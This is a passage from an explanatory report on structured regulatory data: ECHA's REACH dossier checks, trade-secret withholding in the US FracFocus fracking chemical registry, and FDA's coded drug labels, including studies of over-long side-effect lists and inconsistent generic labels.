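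### Industry objections and later results

The German chemical industry association (VCI, 2015) argued that the law requires companies to avoid animal tests where they can, yet companies that did so could at best receive the label "complex". It also called the automated screening too crude for such complicated requirements. The screeners had looked at only some sections of each dossier, so they could have missed information elsewhere, such as in the chemical safety report.

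VCI also objected to the screeners' use of guidance and software in force in 2014 to judge dossiers that companies had prepared for the 2010 deadline. Between those years, ECHA had replaced some of IUCLID's free text with standard fields. In VCI's view, some of these fields had automatically stayed blank in older dossiers, and the screeners had counted the blanks as faults. If so, a company could have supplied the information in 2010 and still appeared to have left it out.

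The Germans then examined many of the undecided cases. In 2018, BfR gave interim results for over 3,800 dossiers, including some for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) contains the final results for that lower tonnage range. The researchers screened 2,053 dossiers for standard tests, then assessed the waivers and substitute data in 500 of them, first against formal criteria and then in more depth.

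| Results | Tonnes a year | Unit | Compliant | Non-compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening, 2015 | Over 1,000 | Whole dossier | 0.1% | 58% | 42% |
| Interim, 2018 | Over 1,000 | Average endpoint | 31% | 32% | About 37% |
| Interim, 2018 | 100 to 1,000 | Average endpoint | 44% | 19% | About 37% |
| Final, 2020 | 100 to 1,000 | Average endpoint | 45% | 24% | 31% |

The later results are averages across endpoints, so the drop from 58% to 32% does not mean that the dossiers improved or that the first screening was too harsh. For seven of the eight endpoints, the first screening found non-compliance of 3% to 15%. The later average for the same tonnage was 32%, so a closer look at the justifications revealed many more faults. The closer look also cleared many endpoints, which supports VCI's complaint about the label "complex".

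Springer and colleagues looked more closely at a small number of complex cases and found recurring faults in the justifications. Companies often skipped the full reproduction study because the substance had shown low toxicity in other tests. This argument can be acceptable if the company also addresses exposure, but most had not. Other companies replaced the 90-day study with shorter ones.

VCI's objection about the 2014 rules is harder to settle, because the first screening did not separate formal faults from substantive gaps. But ECHA's own evaluations also found widespread problems. By the end of 2013, the agency had checked 1,130 dossiers from the first deadline and found 69% non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. That figure may overstate non-compliance among dossiers in general, since ECHA had picked some of them because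 of specific concerns. For the 31 substances where Springer and colleagues could compare their health results with ECHA's decisions, the two roughly agreed.

Even by the later, more generous figures, about a third of the endpoints for high-volume substances fell short of the requirements. Yet ECHA's software had marked nearly all the dossiers submitted for the first deadline as complete.

### Why staff began to check by hand

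ECHA added a manual check in June 2016. Food Packaging Forum reports that the agency's Board of Appeal, which rules on challenges to its decisions, had found that ECHA "failed to adequately examine the completeness" of one company's dossier. The board also confirmed that ECHA could reopen a dossier it had accepted and revoke the registration if the company did not supply missing information by a deadline.

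According to Sanchez Saez, the aim was to stop dossiers that contained "manifestly irrelevant data" in place of the required information. The software could detect whether a field had an entry, but not whether the entry was relevant. ECHA also wanted to avoid spending time on missing information during its later, more thorough evaluations.

Staff concentrate on entries that software cannot judge, such as the identity of the substance, the reasons for waivers and the content of the chemical safety report. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) describes entries that they do not accept:

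- **A name that is not a name.** Companies must enter the substance's chemical name. Some text in the field is not enough, and staff treat "not available" as incomplete.
- **An empty template.** IUCLID offers text templates that list the points a company has to cover, for instance when it describes how it makes a substance of variable composition. A company that submits the template without adding the details has put text in the field but has described nothing.
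- **A general denial of exposure.** A company cannot leave out its estimates of workers' exposure by stating that exposure is negligible. It has to show this with numbers.

Waivers are a subtler problem because IUCLID supplies the wording. To waive a test, the company picks a reason from a list, then a standard phrase that justifies it. ECHA warns that a listed phrase may not apply to the company's case. For example, a company need not test how a substance breaks down in water if its solubility is below 1 milligram per litre. If the solvent's maker picked a phrase to that effect, the entry would look correct even if the solvent dissolved easily. A reader would notice the contradiction on seeing the solubility result in another section. If no standard phrase fits, the company has to choose "other" and explain its reason in free text.

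A company that claims a test is technically impossible must name the method it tried and the property of the substance that prevented the test. This makes it harder to claim impossibility without a reason and helps expose false claims.

The Validation assistant does not cover the manual checks, so a clean result from it does not guarantee acceptance. If a dossier covers several nanoforms, the tool also cannot determine whether each has a complete set of data. ECHA stresses that even the manual check only establishes whether the required information is there. The quality of that information is left to later evaluation.

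ECHA changed the software at the same time. In the old version, a company could tick "yes" to state that the laboratory had tested the registered substance, and describe the test material in free text. The new version, IUCLID 6, replaced this with a structured record of the material's composition. That makes it easier to spot a study of the wrong material, one of the faults the German screeners had found most often. The agency also began to require the full concentration range of a substance's components, where a typical value had been enough before.

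### What the manual check caught

Teknoscienze's *Enhanced completeness check delivers its first results* gives figures for roughly the first eight months of the enhanced check. Staff checked 1,653 dossiers, 33% of those submitted, and asked for better information on 329, or 20% of those checked. Problems with substance identity affected 180 dossiers, and weak reasons for waivers affected 136. There were also problems with 33 testing proposals and 11 chemical safety reports. Some dossiers had more than one problem.

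Certain features of a dossier trigger the manual check, so the 20% is not an error rate for all dossiers. The 329 dossiers make up between 6% and 7% of all incoming dossiers. The software could not judge these entries, so most of them would probably have passed under the old system.

Of the dossiers that ECHA sent back, 95% passed on the second attempt. The agency rejected the rest because the company missed the deadline or the dossier failed again. The high pass rate suggests that most companies either had the missing information or could get it quickly. Some may also have learned to write a justification good enough for a check that does not assess quality. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

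The check has since become routine. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 13,978 new and updated dossiers, of which staff checked 31% by hand. ECHA asked for improvements 639 times, well below the 900 it had expected. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, some of the latter because companies had not paid the fee. Nearly 99% of its decisions were positive, which means somewhat more than the 97% of 2011 because staff had looked at the entries most open to abuse.

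### Compliance checks and enforcement

ECHA's experts evaluate the science during the compliance check, examining whether the studies, waivers and substitute data meet the law's requirements. If the solvent's maker has relied on a poor comparison with another solvent, ECHA can order a 90-day study and set a deadline. It then evaluates the new information. If the company does not respond, ECHA informs the national authorities, which handle enforcement.

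A compliance check takes far longer than a completeness check, so ECHA can do one for only a minority of dossiers. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising that minimum to 20%. Under the same plan, ECHA would also screen every dossier submitted before the 2018 deadline and start checks on at least 30% of substances.

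ECHA has found something missing in most of these checks. In 2016 it asked for more data in 168 of 183 checks, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2020, 271 checks led to 240 draft decisions (88%), according to CIRS Group. These shares are higher than the 69% found by 2013, but dossiers did not necessarily get worse, because about 70% of the early checks covered only part of a dossier, which gave ECHA fewer chances to find a gap. ECHA also doesn't choose dossiers purely at random, so none of these rates applies to the database as a whole.

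In 2025 ECHA completed 190 full compliance checks and concluded 180 follow-up cases, against a target of 200 for each. It attributed the shortfalls to changes in staff capacity and IT problems. It issued 208 final decisions, exceeding its target. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) also lists 24 targeted checks. One check can cover several dossiers because companies share data, and the full checks covered more than 1,170. Since 2009, ECHA has checked 23.5% of all dossiers.

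ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) summarises the agency's 2026 report on how the law worked from 2021 to 2025. In that period, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and requested 6,693 pieces of information in 1,198 decisions. It has now checked 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes. Many dossiers still do not comply, and most companies that registered nanoforms have not supplied the required toxicity data.

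These checks have filled gaps. ECHA (2023) found more animal studies of long-term effects in its database than three years earlier, and attributed the increase mainly to compliance checks in which it had rejected companies' substitutes for testing. Those substitutes had already passed the completeness check, so it took an expert's decision to get the tests done.

Dossiers can also go out of date. ECHA's announcement of the 2026 report, reproduced by Certifico (2026), lists late updates among the main obstacles to evaluating risks. According to Food Packaging Forum, an earlier inspection project found that 55% of companies had no system for keeping their dossiers up to date. Companies can update dossiers faster under pressure. After ECHA publicly criticised the quality of dossiers, an industry programme updated more than 1,700 of them in the second half of 2019.

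EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that inspectors found no registration for one in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures. A better dossier format would not help in these cases, because the importer never submitted a dossier.

### Searching the whole database

Despite these faults, the database lets ECHA compare substances on a scale that would be impractical with paper files. At a BfR workshop in 2018, ECHA described the data it received as "much better and more structured" since the changes to its software and completeness check. It was already screening all registered substances using both software and manual work, and increasingly assessed them in groups.

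Similar chemicals often have similar hazards. If regulators restrict one solvent, manufacturers may switch to a close relative that is just as harmful but nobody has examined. ECHA can search for related structures to consider such chemicals as a group, and to see which have their own test results and which rely on results for another member.

ECHA's screening in 2025 produced a shortlist for EU member states of about 70 substances, some in groups, that might need an official EU-wide hazard classification. ECHA also assessed six groups as candidates for restrictions and concluded that three needed no further action for now. It screened another 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes, or moved above that level, in 2024, and found that 18 of them might need an official classification or a restriction. Screening can therefore save work on substances of low concern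 as well as find dangerous ones.

ECHA also supplies the data to researchers who develop alternatives to animal tests, and a growing number of authorities outside the EU have adopted IUCLID. In the German project, Oertel and colleagues relied on the dossiers' structure to screen 2,053 of them for standard tests using database queries. This would have taken far longer if each company had written its own report.

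If ECHA searches only test results for substances that harm reproduction, it will miss any that nobody has tested because the maker waived the study. But IUCLID marks waivers separately, so ECHA can also search for those and find the substances for which it has a justification instead of a result.

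## Public reports of fracking chemicals

ECHA's dossiers were in a database format from the start. FracFocus, the US registry of chemicals that oil and gas companies inject into wells, began as a collection of PDFs, and its data became downloadable four years later. Researchers have studied the registry before and after that change. They have also measured how often companies withhold ingredients as trade secrets, and whether a different layout leads them to withhold less.

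Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to open cracks that let out oil or gas. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual fluid as more than 85% water, plus a proppant, which is sand or another solid that holds the cracks open. Another 0.5% to 2% is chemicals that kill bacteria, reduce friction or prevent corrosion. Spills and leaks can carry these chemicals into drinking water.

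Two quasi-public bodies, the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, opened FracFocus for voluntary reports in 2011. Two states required its use that year and 14 did in 2013, according to the US Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's draft *Task Force Report on FracFocus 2.0* (2014). *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) lists 16: Alabama, Alaska, Colorado, Kentucky, Michigan, Nebraska, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Texas, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia. Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Ohio let companies choose between FracFocus and another channel. Underhill and colleagues count 23 states that require FracFocus.

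The operator, the company that runs the well, files one form per fracking job. The form gives the well's location, the date and the volume of water, then lists the products pumped in, with their suppliers and purposes. Under each product, the operator enters the ingredients, their maximum concentrations and their CAS numbers. A CAS number, such as 67-56-1 for methanol, identifies one substance even if that substance has several names.

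### From PDFs to downloadable data

At first, a visitor to FracFocus could only look up one well at a time and open its PDF. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) obtained 39,136 PDFs for its *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) and wrote software to turn them into a database. Some operators had added or removed rows and columns in the template. The software could extract nothing from 606 forms, and it recovered the well's details but not the ingredients from another 1,513.

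FracFocus 2.0, which became compulsory for filers in June 2013, added dropdown menus and automatic formatting, but the public still got PDFs. The raw data became available in May 2015, as Peltz (2015) reported in *FracFocus Enters the Era of Big Data*. According to FracFocus' *Data Download* page, the registry now updates the files five days a week. The files omit the chemicals from forms in the original format, so anyone who wants chemical data from the earliest years still has to use the PDFs.

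The download made national studies much easier. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analysed 96,449 forms, and Trickey and colleagues started from more than four million chemical entries. Open-FF (2026), an open-source project that cleans the data, covers over six million entries from more than 200,000 forms.

Open-FF also estimates how much of each chemical went into a well, which the PDFs do not give. For example, 16 million gallons of water, about the median for a job in 2022, weighs about 133 million pounds. If that water makes up 88% of the fluid, the fluid weighs about 152 million pounds, and a chemical listed at 0.01% weighs about 15,000 pounds. These estimates are upper limits because operators report maximum concentrations.

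Comparing forms can also expose omissions that nobody would notice in a single PDF. Operators increasingly reuse water that comes back out of wells, which often contains hydrocarbons and metals. Open-FF's *Holes in FracFocus* (2024) found 6,811 forms that listed this "produced water" only as water. About 120 Texas forms from 2018 and 2019 listed benzene in it, and they accounted for 99% of all the benzene reported to FracFocus. The other wells probably received some benzene too.

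### Misspelled names and invalid numbers

EPA found hydrochloric acid entered as "Hydroogen Chloride" and ethylene glycol as "Ethylene Dlyco". A person can correct these at a glance, but a search for the right name will miss them. Other errors are harder to resolve. Some operators wrote "sodium chlorite", a more toxic chemical, beside the CAS number for sodium chloride, or table salt. EPA went by the number, though no one can tell from the form alone whether the name or the number was wrong.

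Of the 1.2 million ingredient entries that EPA extracted, 35% had no valid CAS number. Operators had left some numbers blank or claimed them as secrets, and the conversion from PDF had put others in the wrong column. *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals* (2012), by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, found that 29% of the CAS numbers reported in one month of Texas data did not exist in the official registry.

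Trickey and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of entries in the later formats as errors or otherwise invalid. Comparing this with EPA's 35% exaggerates the improvement because, unlike EPA, they counted secrets separately and had no PDFs to convert. But the form probably helped. Version 2.0 does not accept an ingredient without an entry for the CAS number and shows a warning if it is badly formatted, and version 3.0 added error messages for invalid numbers.

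Checks like these cannot catch a real number for the wrong substance. On five forms, the number given for the proppant belongs to estradiol, a human hormone. Open-FF considers this a prank. The checks also don't help with free text in other fields, where the supplier Halliburton appears under more than 80 versions of its name. The same product can also have different ingredients from one form to the next. Open-FF found at least 40 versions of a product called Plexsurf 240e, and one ingredient, at 15% of the product, appeared in only one of the eight most common versions. Some ingredients never reach the registry because operators often copy their lists from safety data sheets, which don't have to name ingredients considered non-hazardous.

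### How often companies withhold ingredients

EPA identified secrets by searching for 239 terms that operators had used to mark an ingredient as confidential. The Energy Department's task force obtained its figures from FracFocus. Trickey and colleagues checked CAS numbers against seven databases and treated invalid ones as withheld, while Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims of secrecy. For Konschnik and Dayalu, the rate in the table comes from Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*

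| Study | Forms | Period | Forms with something withheld | Entries withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 36,544 | January 2011 to February 2013 | 71% | 11% |
| Secretary of Energy Advisory Board | 12,968 | June to December 2013 | 84% | 16% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | 96,449 | March 2011 to April 2015 | Not given | 16.5% (from 2013) |
| Trickey and colleagues | 108,137 | 2011 to 2018 | 89% | 18% |
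| Underhill and colleagues | About 132,000 | 2014 to 2022 | 83% | Not given |

The rates for forms are much higher than those for entries because a form is counted if even one entry in its long list is secret. Neither rate gives the number of secret chemicals, because a single entry, such as "surfactant mixture", may stand for several. Trickey and colleagues preferred to count forms for this reason.

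Withholding rose in the early years, but the later trend depends on the measure. Trickey and colleagues found something withheld on 90% of version 2.0 forms and 85% of version 3.0 forms. They suggest that the new error messages may explain part of the drop, because their study counts an invalid number as withholding. Underhill and colleagues used a stricter definition and found that the share of forms with a secret rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. But their figures imply that the average number of secret entries per job, excluding proppants, fell from about 5.4 to 3.4.

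The weight withheld quadrupled, from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. Much of this growth came from bigger jobs and from proppants, which now often have proprietary coatings. *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Policy and Data Analysis* reports that the average share of the fluid's mass withheld fell by about 47% between 2013 and 2019. The two results are compatible. Dividing the average weight withheld per job by the median weight of a job, both from Underhill and colleagues, gives roughly 0.10% in 2014, 0.06% in 2019 and 0.15% in 2022. By this rough measure, the share withheld fell between 2014 and 2019, then rose above its 2014 level by 2022.

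### Listing chemicals apart from products

Companies mainly want to protect the recipes of their products. FracFocus therefore offers a "systems approach", in which the operator lists the products and the chemicals separately, without linking them. Suppose an operator pumps two products into a well:

| Layout | What the form contains |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Corrosion inhibitor A: methanol 0.003%, propargyl alcohol 0.001% |
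| | Scale inhibitor B: methanol 0.002%, ethylene glycol 0.006% |
| Separate lists | Products: corrosion inhibitor A, scale inhibitor B |
| | Chemicals: ethylene glycol 0.006%, methanol 0.005%, propargyl alcohol 0.001% |

With either layout, a neighbour of the well can learn how much methanol went into it. With separate lists, a competitor cannot tell which product contained the propargyl alcohol or how the methanol was divided among the products. A real form may list dozens of chemicals, which makes the recipes even harder to reconstruct.

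Early on, Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding rates were a quarter as high when companies used separate lists. But only about 1% of version 2.0 forms used them, and the companies that chose to may already have been more willing to disclose.

In 2016, version 3.0 made separate lists the default but still allowed the traditional layout. Trickey and colleagues found that from July to September 2016, operators withheld some information on 76% of forms with separate lists and 93% of traditional forms. By the last quarter of 2018, the rate was slightly higher on forms with separate lists, at 88% compared with 85% on traditional forms.

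The data on individual operators are a little more favourable. Among operators new to separate lists, those that switched completely went from withholding information on 92% of forms to 78%, while those that kept the traditional layout went from 98% to 95%. This suggests that the layout had some effect, although operators chose their own layout and the results cover the whole period, including the better early months.

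Counting the forms that withhold any chemical can also hide partial progress, because a form still counts if the operator cuts the number withheld from ten to one. *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Policy and Data Analysis* found that in 2019, operators withheld an average of 0.044% of the fluid's mass on forms with separate lists, compared with 0.132% on traditional forms. Separate lists may therefore have reduced the amount withheld without often leading to full disclosure.

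When forms list chemicals separately from products, readers can no longer tell who supplied a chemical or what it was for, even when the chemical is not secret. They can find the wells that used Plexsurf 240e but cannot check whether its reported ingredients vary. Underhill and colleagues had to leave these forms out when ranking suppliers by their use of secrecy claims. Konschnik and Dayalu favour separate lists but want states to keep the power to request the ingredients of each product.

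### The dispute over trade secrets

A supplier that develops a better friction reducer will earn less from it if competitors can copy the recipe from a public form. The task force accepted this concern but argued that separate lists would pose little or no risk of revealing recipes. Halliburton took "strong exception" to that assessment, according to Trellis. The company also said many of the withheld chemicals were not hazardous under workplace law or were present only in very small quantities.

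There is some evidence that the official figures overstate secrecy. One company told the task force that it had claimed secrecy for 400 of almost 58,000 chemicals, or 0.7%. Readers of FracFocus may mistake a blank CAS number or a concentration of zero for a secrecy claim.

Critics reply that nobody outside the company can check whether a secret ingredient is harmless. Workplace law also does not settle the matter, because it covers people who handle a chemical, not those who might drink it. The quantities can be substantial, with a median of 1,689 pounds per secret entry in 2022, excluding proppants.

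Critics also object to how companies claim secrecy. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* notes that companies decide for themselves what to withhold, without uniform criteria or outside review. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013) points out that FracFocus is not subject to public records laws, so a landowner may have no way to challenge a claim unless the company also reported to the state. The task force wanted companies to document and attest to their claims, as Wyoming and Arkansas required, but its own data give little reason to expect this to reduce secrecy claims much. In the second half of 2013, operators claimed secrets on 92% of forms in Wyoming and on all 246 in Arkansas.

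California went further and barred companies from withholding chemicals' identities. Operators there had claimed secrets on 67% of forms in the second half of 2013. From 2014 to 2022, they did so on 8 of 2,253 forms, all for jobs that were offshore or had begun before the ban. Separate lists alone did not nearly eliminate withholding in Virginia, where every version 3.0 form used them but operators still withheld something on 49%.

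A 2022 Colorado law combined separate lists with a ban on secrets. Suppliers give the state the ingredients of their products, operators report which products they used, and the state publishes an alphabetical list of chemicals. The state can therefore see which chemicals are in each product, but the public can't. *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt, 2025), a report for environmental and health groups, found lists for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells by May 2025. The state acknowledged that a number of companies had not complied. Some of the published lists also appeared incomplete. At one site with 15 wells, operators had reported at least 12 secret chemicals to FracFocus, but the state's list added only two chemicals to those already public on FracFocus.

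## Coded drug labels in the United States

A drug label here means the full prescribing information written for doctors, not the sticker on the bottle. It covers what the drug treats, how much to give and what harm it can do. In the United States, these labels combine fields with long passages of free text, whereas FracFocus forms consist almost entirely of fields. Most of the labels' information about side effects is in the free text.

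Companies submit labels to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as Structured Product Labeling (SPL), a format based on XML, which marks each part of a document with a named tag that software can recognise. According to FDA's *Indexing Structured Product Labeling* (2008), the agency's drug centre has accepted no other electronic format since 31 October 2005.

### One label, from codes to prose

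Eliquis is a blood thinner whose active ingredient is apixaban. The file for its label, FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use* (2025), opens with the document type, date and version. The table also includes ingredient and package codes, taken from copies of FDA's data on MedPath and NDCList's *Product Images Eliquis*. It adds a section code from FDA's list of headings and a sentence from the label on FDA's website.

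| Part of the label | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | 34391-3 (human prescription drug label) | Code |
| Version | 30, dated 17 April 2025 | Number and date |
| Active ingredient | 3Z9Y7UWC1J (apixaban), 2.5 mg | Code and quantity |
| Package | 0003-0893-21 (bottle of 60 tablets) | Code |
| Section heading | 43685-7 (Warnings and Precautions) | Code |
| Text of the section | "ELIQUIS can cause serious, potentially fatal, bleeding." | Free text |

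Software can compare every row except the last across all labels. Inactive ingredients also have codes, so a pharmacist can find tablets that contain lactose by searching for the codes for anhydrous lactose and lactose monohydrate. FDA's *Structured Product Labeling Resources* lists controlled vocabularies for a product's colour, shape and flavour, but companies describe its side effects in prose.

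The section codes partly indicate severity. A boxed warning is for dangers such as death or permanent disability, and "Warnings and Precautions" covers reactions that should affect how doctors prescribe the drug or care for the patient. "Adverse Reactions" covers everything from serious to minor reactions. A computer can use the codes to find the adverse reactions section of the Eliquis label, but it retrieves a passage of text rather than a list.

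FDA automatically checks the files. One rule, for example, tests whether the company's code in the package number matches the code registered to that company. Such rules can catch mismatched identifiers but not a missing side effect. FDA also warns that it has not verified the contents of the files in its public database, which may include changes it is still reviewing.

### Getting the reactions out of the text

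In 2008, FDA pointed out that a search for "hepatotoxicity" misses any drug label that uses the term "liver toxicity". A hospital looking for every drug that can damage the liver could therefore miss some. The agency planned to solve this by indexing the labels, which means attaching coded tags that do not appear in print. After a pilot, it decided to write the tags itself because it thought this would be more efficient and consistent than leaving the job to companies.

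FDA began by indexing drug classes. In *Indexing Structured Product Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the agency announced that it would next index the conditions each drug treats, as resources permitted, and suggested warnings, adverse reactions and interactions as later candidates. In December 2025, DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's website for drug labels, offered 2,952 index files for drug classes and 176,506 for billing units, but none for adverse reactions or the conditions drugs treat. Billing units are much easier to code. According to FDA's *Structured Product Labeling Indexing*, there are only three (gram, millilitre and each), and an outside organisation assigns them.

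To find out what coding adverse reactions would involve, FDA and the National Library of Medicine had people do it by hand for 200 recently approved drugs, including Eliquis. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, 2018) describes the work. Four annotators, two of them doctors, marked every adverse reaction in the relevant sections. Two of the four worked on each section independently and then settled their differences, with help from the other two if necessary. On a scale where 100 means both marked the same things, their agreement averaged about 75 for the first 100 labels and 85.5 for the rest.

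Trained readers disagreed because a section on adverse reactions also mentions other things, such as the disease the drug treats, patients' other illnesses and the effects of related drugs. The label for Simponi Aria, an arthritis drug, attributes acute liver failure to the drug's class, not to the drug itself. It also mentions raised liver enzymes as background about other medicines patients took during the trial. A simple word search would have put both on the drug's list of side effects.

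The annotators found 5,098 distinct reactions and matched them to terms in MedDRA (the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities), an international controlled vocabulary that regulators also use to code reports of side effects. MedDRA has five levels. In version 19.0, the lowest level contained 75,818 terms, many of them synonyms, grouped under 21,920 "preferred terms." Higher levels group the preferred terms under broader headings, up to whole organ systems.

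Some reactions did not exactly match a single MedDRA term. "Bleeding into an operated joint", from the Eliquis label, needed two terms, one for bleeding into a joint and one for bleeding from a procedure. The closest match for "flexor tendon ruptures" was "Tendon rupture", which doesn't specify the kind of tendon. After MedDRA's editors reviewed the difficult cases, 73 reactions still had no match and 83 had only a vaguer one. Together these are about 3% of the total, so matching reactions to the vocabulary was a smaller obstacle than reading the labels.

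In *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA*, Wu, Ingle and colleagues (2019) covered more labels by searching them with software. They searched the labels of 1,164 single-ingredient drugs for MedDRA terms and found 3,819 preferred terms, including 460 in boxed warnings, 2,023 in warnings and precautions, and 2,961 in adverse reactions. The coded headings let them compare sections. Heart attack appeared in 9% of boxed warnings and 17% of sections on warnings and precautions, while hypersensitivity appeared in 3% and 31%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the seriousness of hypersensitivity varies a lot from drug to drug, which a count over whole labels would have hidden.

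But the search counted terms even when they did not describe adverse reactions. "Pregnancy" was among the twenty most common terms in boxed warnings, and "HIV infection" was found for antivirals, including some that treat HIV. The search engine also ignored the single letters A and D, so any mention of hepatitis counted as both hepatitis A and hepatitis D. The study's totals therefore reflect the terms used in the labels better than the harm the drugs cause.

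Better software has narrowed the gap. When Demner-Fushman and colleagues tried an established text-mining program on their 200 labels, its most inclusive setting found 72% of the reactions, and 38% of what it flagged was wrong. *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp* (Neyarapally, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model FDA researchers had trained on drug labels scored 86.5 out of 100 on a test based on the same 200 labels. That is close to the agreement between two human annotators, although the scores come from different comparisons. Neyarapally and colleagues still want a person to check the results.

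### Download, search and tracking of changes

Although the reactions are still in prose, SPL made labels much easier to obtain and search. Companies that supply drug databases to hospitals and clinics used to type in much of the information by hand. Now DailyMed offers all the labels for download, with daily, weekly and monthly updates. openFDA's *Structured Product Labeling* describes a service that lets other software request labels section by section.

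In June 2026, FDA's own search tool, FDALabel, had 59,274 labels for prescription drugs and biological products and 100,766 for drugs sold without a prescription. Users can search within a specific part of the labels, such as looking for "pregnancy" only in boxed warnings, and export the results to a spreadsheet. They can also search by MedDRA term, but FDA cautions that this may miss some adverse events because companies do not have to use MedDRA terms in labels.

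Researchers have used the downloads to check labels against other sources. In *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels to support drug safety*, Boyce, Horn and colleagues (2013) converted 36,344 labels into a linked database and compared the labels for 29 psychiatric drugs with a Department of Veterans Affairs list of drug interactions. For each of the 20 antidepressants among them, at least one label seemed to lack an interaction on the list. Boyce and colleagues call this result exploratory because they matched names by text search and did not establish how many of the omissions were real.

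Changes are also easier to follow. Many side effects are discovered only after approval, often through reports from doctors and patients, and companies then revise the label. FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview* describes a public database of such revisions since January 2016. The database records which section changed but does not cover generic drugs.

Neyarapally and colleagues developed LabelComp, a tool that compares two versions of a drug label and highlights new adverse events. In a test on drugs approved in 2021 and 2022, it missed one adverse event out of 483. Their scores on the strictest of three standards imply that about a third of its flags were wrong or referred to events already in the earlier version. Because the tool works on PDFs from FDA's database of approved drugs, its developers had to write rules for recognising page footers and putting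 two-column text in order. SPL files already mark where each section begins, but they may differ from the version FDA last approved.

### Over-warning

SPL also allowed researchers to measure how many side effects labels list. In December 2009, Jon Duke of the Regenstrief Institute and colleagues downloaded every drug label on DailyMed and extracted the adverse events with their own program, SPLICER, which had been 94% accurate in an earlier test. The team published the results in 2011, and the figures here come from Psychiatric News. The 5,602 labels they analysed contained 534,125 adverse events. The median label listed 49 different ones and the average was about 70, but 84 labels listed more than 300, and the longest list had 525. Lists were longer for newer drugs and for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs.

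FDA had tried to prevent this in 2006 by issuing guidelines to discourage companies from listing every reported event, however rare or minor. Duke and colleagues saw no sign that the guidelines had reduced "overwarning", their term for listing so many events that the important ones become hard to find. But their data are a snapshot from only three years later, and FDA was still phasing in its new label rules in 2008, so the guidelines may not have had time to work.

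In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Expanding side-effect labels 'overwhelm' docs*, Duke said that much of this labelling had less to do with toxicity "than with protecting manufacturers from potential lawsuits". An American patient who suffers a side effect can sue the manufacturer of a brand-name drug for failing to warn about it. If the label mentions the effect, the company can point to the warning. If the company had received a few reports and left the effect out, it may have to explain that decision to a jury. Adding a line to the label costs the company almost nothing, but it takes up the time and attention of the doctors who have to read it.

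The counts do not prove that companies think this way. Newer drugs may have longer lists because their makers ran larger trials or recorded events more carefully, and drugs that more people take generate more reports. But neither explains why an event stays on the list when there is little reason to think the drug caused it. Duke wanted FDA to require companies to reassess the evidence for such events periodically, and to define which effects are minor enough to leave out.

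A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know which reactions are likely, which are dangerous and which matter for this patient. A list of 300 events makes that harder, especially if it puts a headache that a few trial participants happened to have near a reaction that could kill someone. A check for completeness would still give full marks to the label with 525 events. Two pharmacists who commented on the study, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, wanted companies to rank warnings by importance and to test whether prescribers understand the labels and can use them in decisions, according to UCSF School of Pharmacy. Duke and colleagues measured the length of the lists but not their effect on prescribing, so the harm to patients is plausible but unmeasured.

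### Different labels for the same drug

US law requires a generic drug to have the same safety labelling as the brand-name drug it copies. Duke and colleagues used SPLICER to test whether labels complied. According to Indiana University School of Medicine's *Regenstrief study finds that generic drugs often have incorrect safety labeling* (2012), they examined 9,105 labels, which included 1,040 drugs with labels from more than one manufacturer. For 68% of these drugs, the labels disagreed about side effects. Most of the differences were small, but for 9% they exceeded 10 side effects. Some labels were out of date or incomplete, and one contained the safety information for a different drug.

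SPLICER's own mistakes could account for some of the disagreement. But the program should have made the same mistakes on labels with identical text, so false differences would arise mainly where the wording or layout varied. The researchers also confirmed that some of the faults were real, including tables that manufacturers had left out, according to *Study*, a blog post from the consumer group Public Citizen. SPL could not prevent such faults, because a file with a missing table still has a coded heading for adverse reactions and some text beneath it.

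The format doesn't keep copies of a label consistent with each other either. Boyce and colleagues found 111 labels for products containing the antidepressant bupropion and 85 for citalopram. When a new risk emerges, someone has to update each one. In testimony on generic labelling, Zieve of Public Citizen cited research in which safety changes came between 2 and 63 years after a drug's approval. By then the brand-name company may have stopped selling the drug, which leaves makers of generics without a current label to copy.

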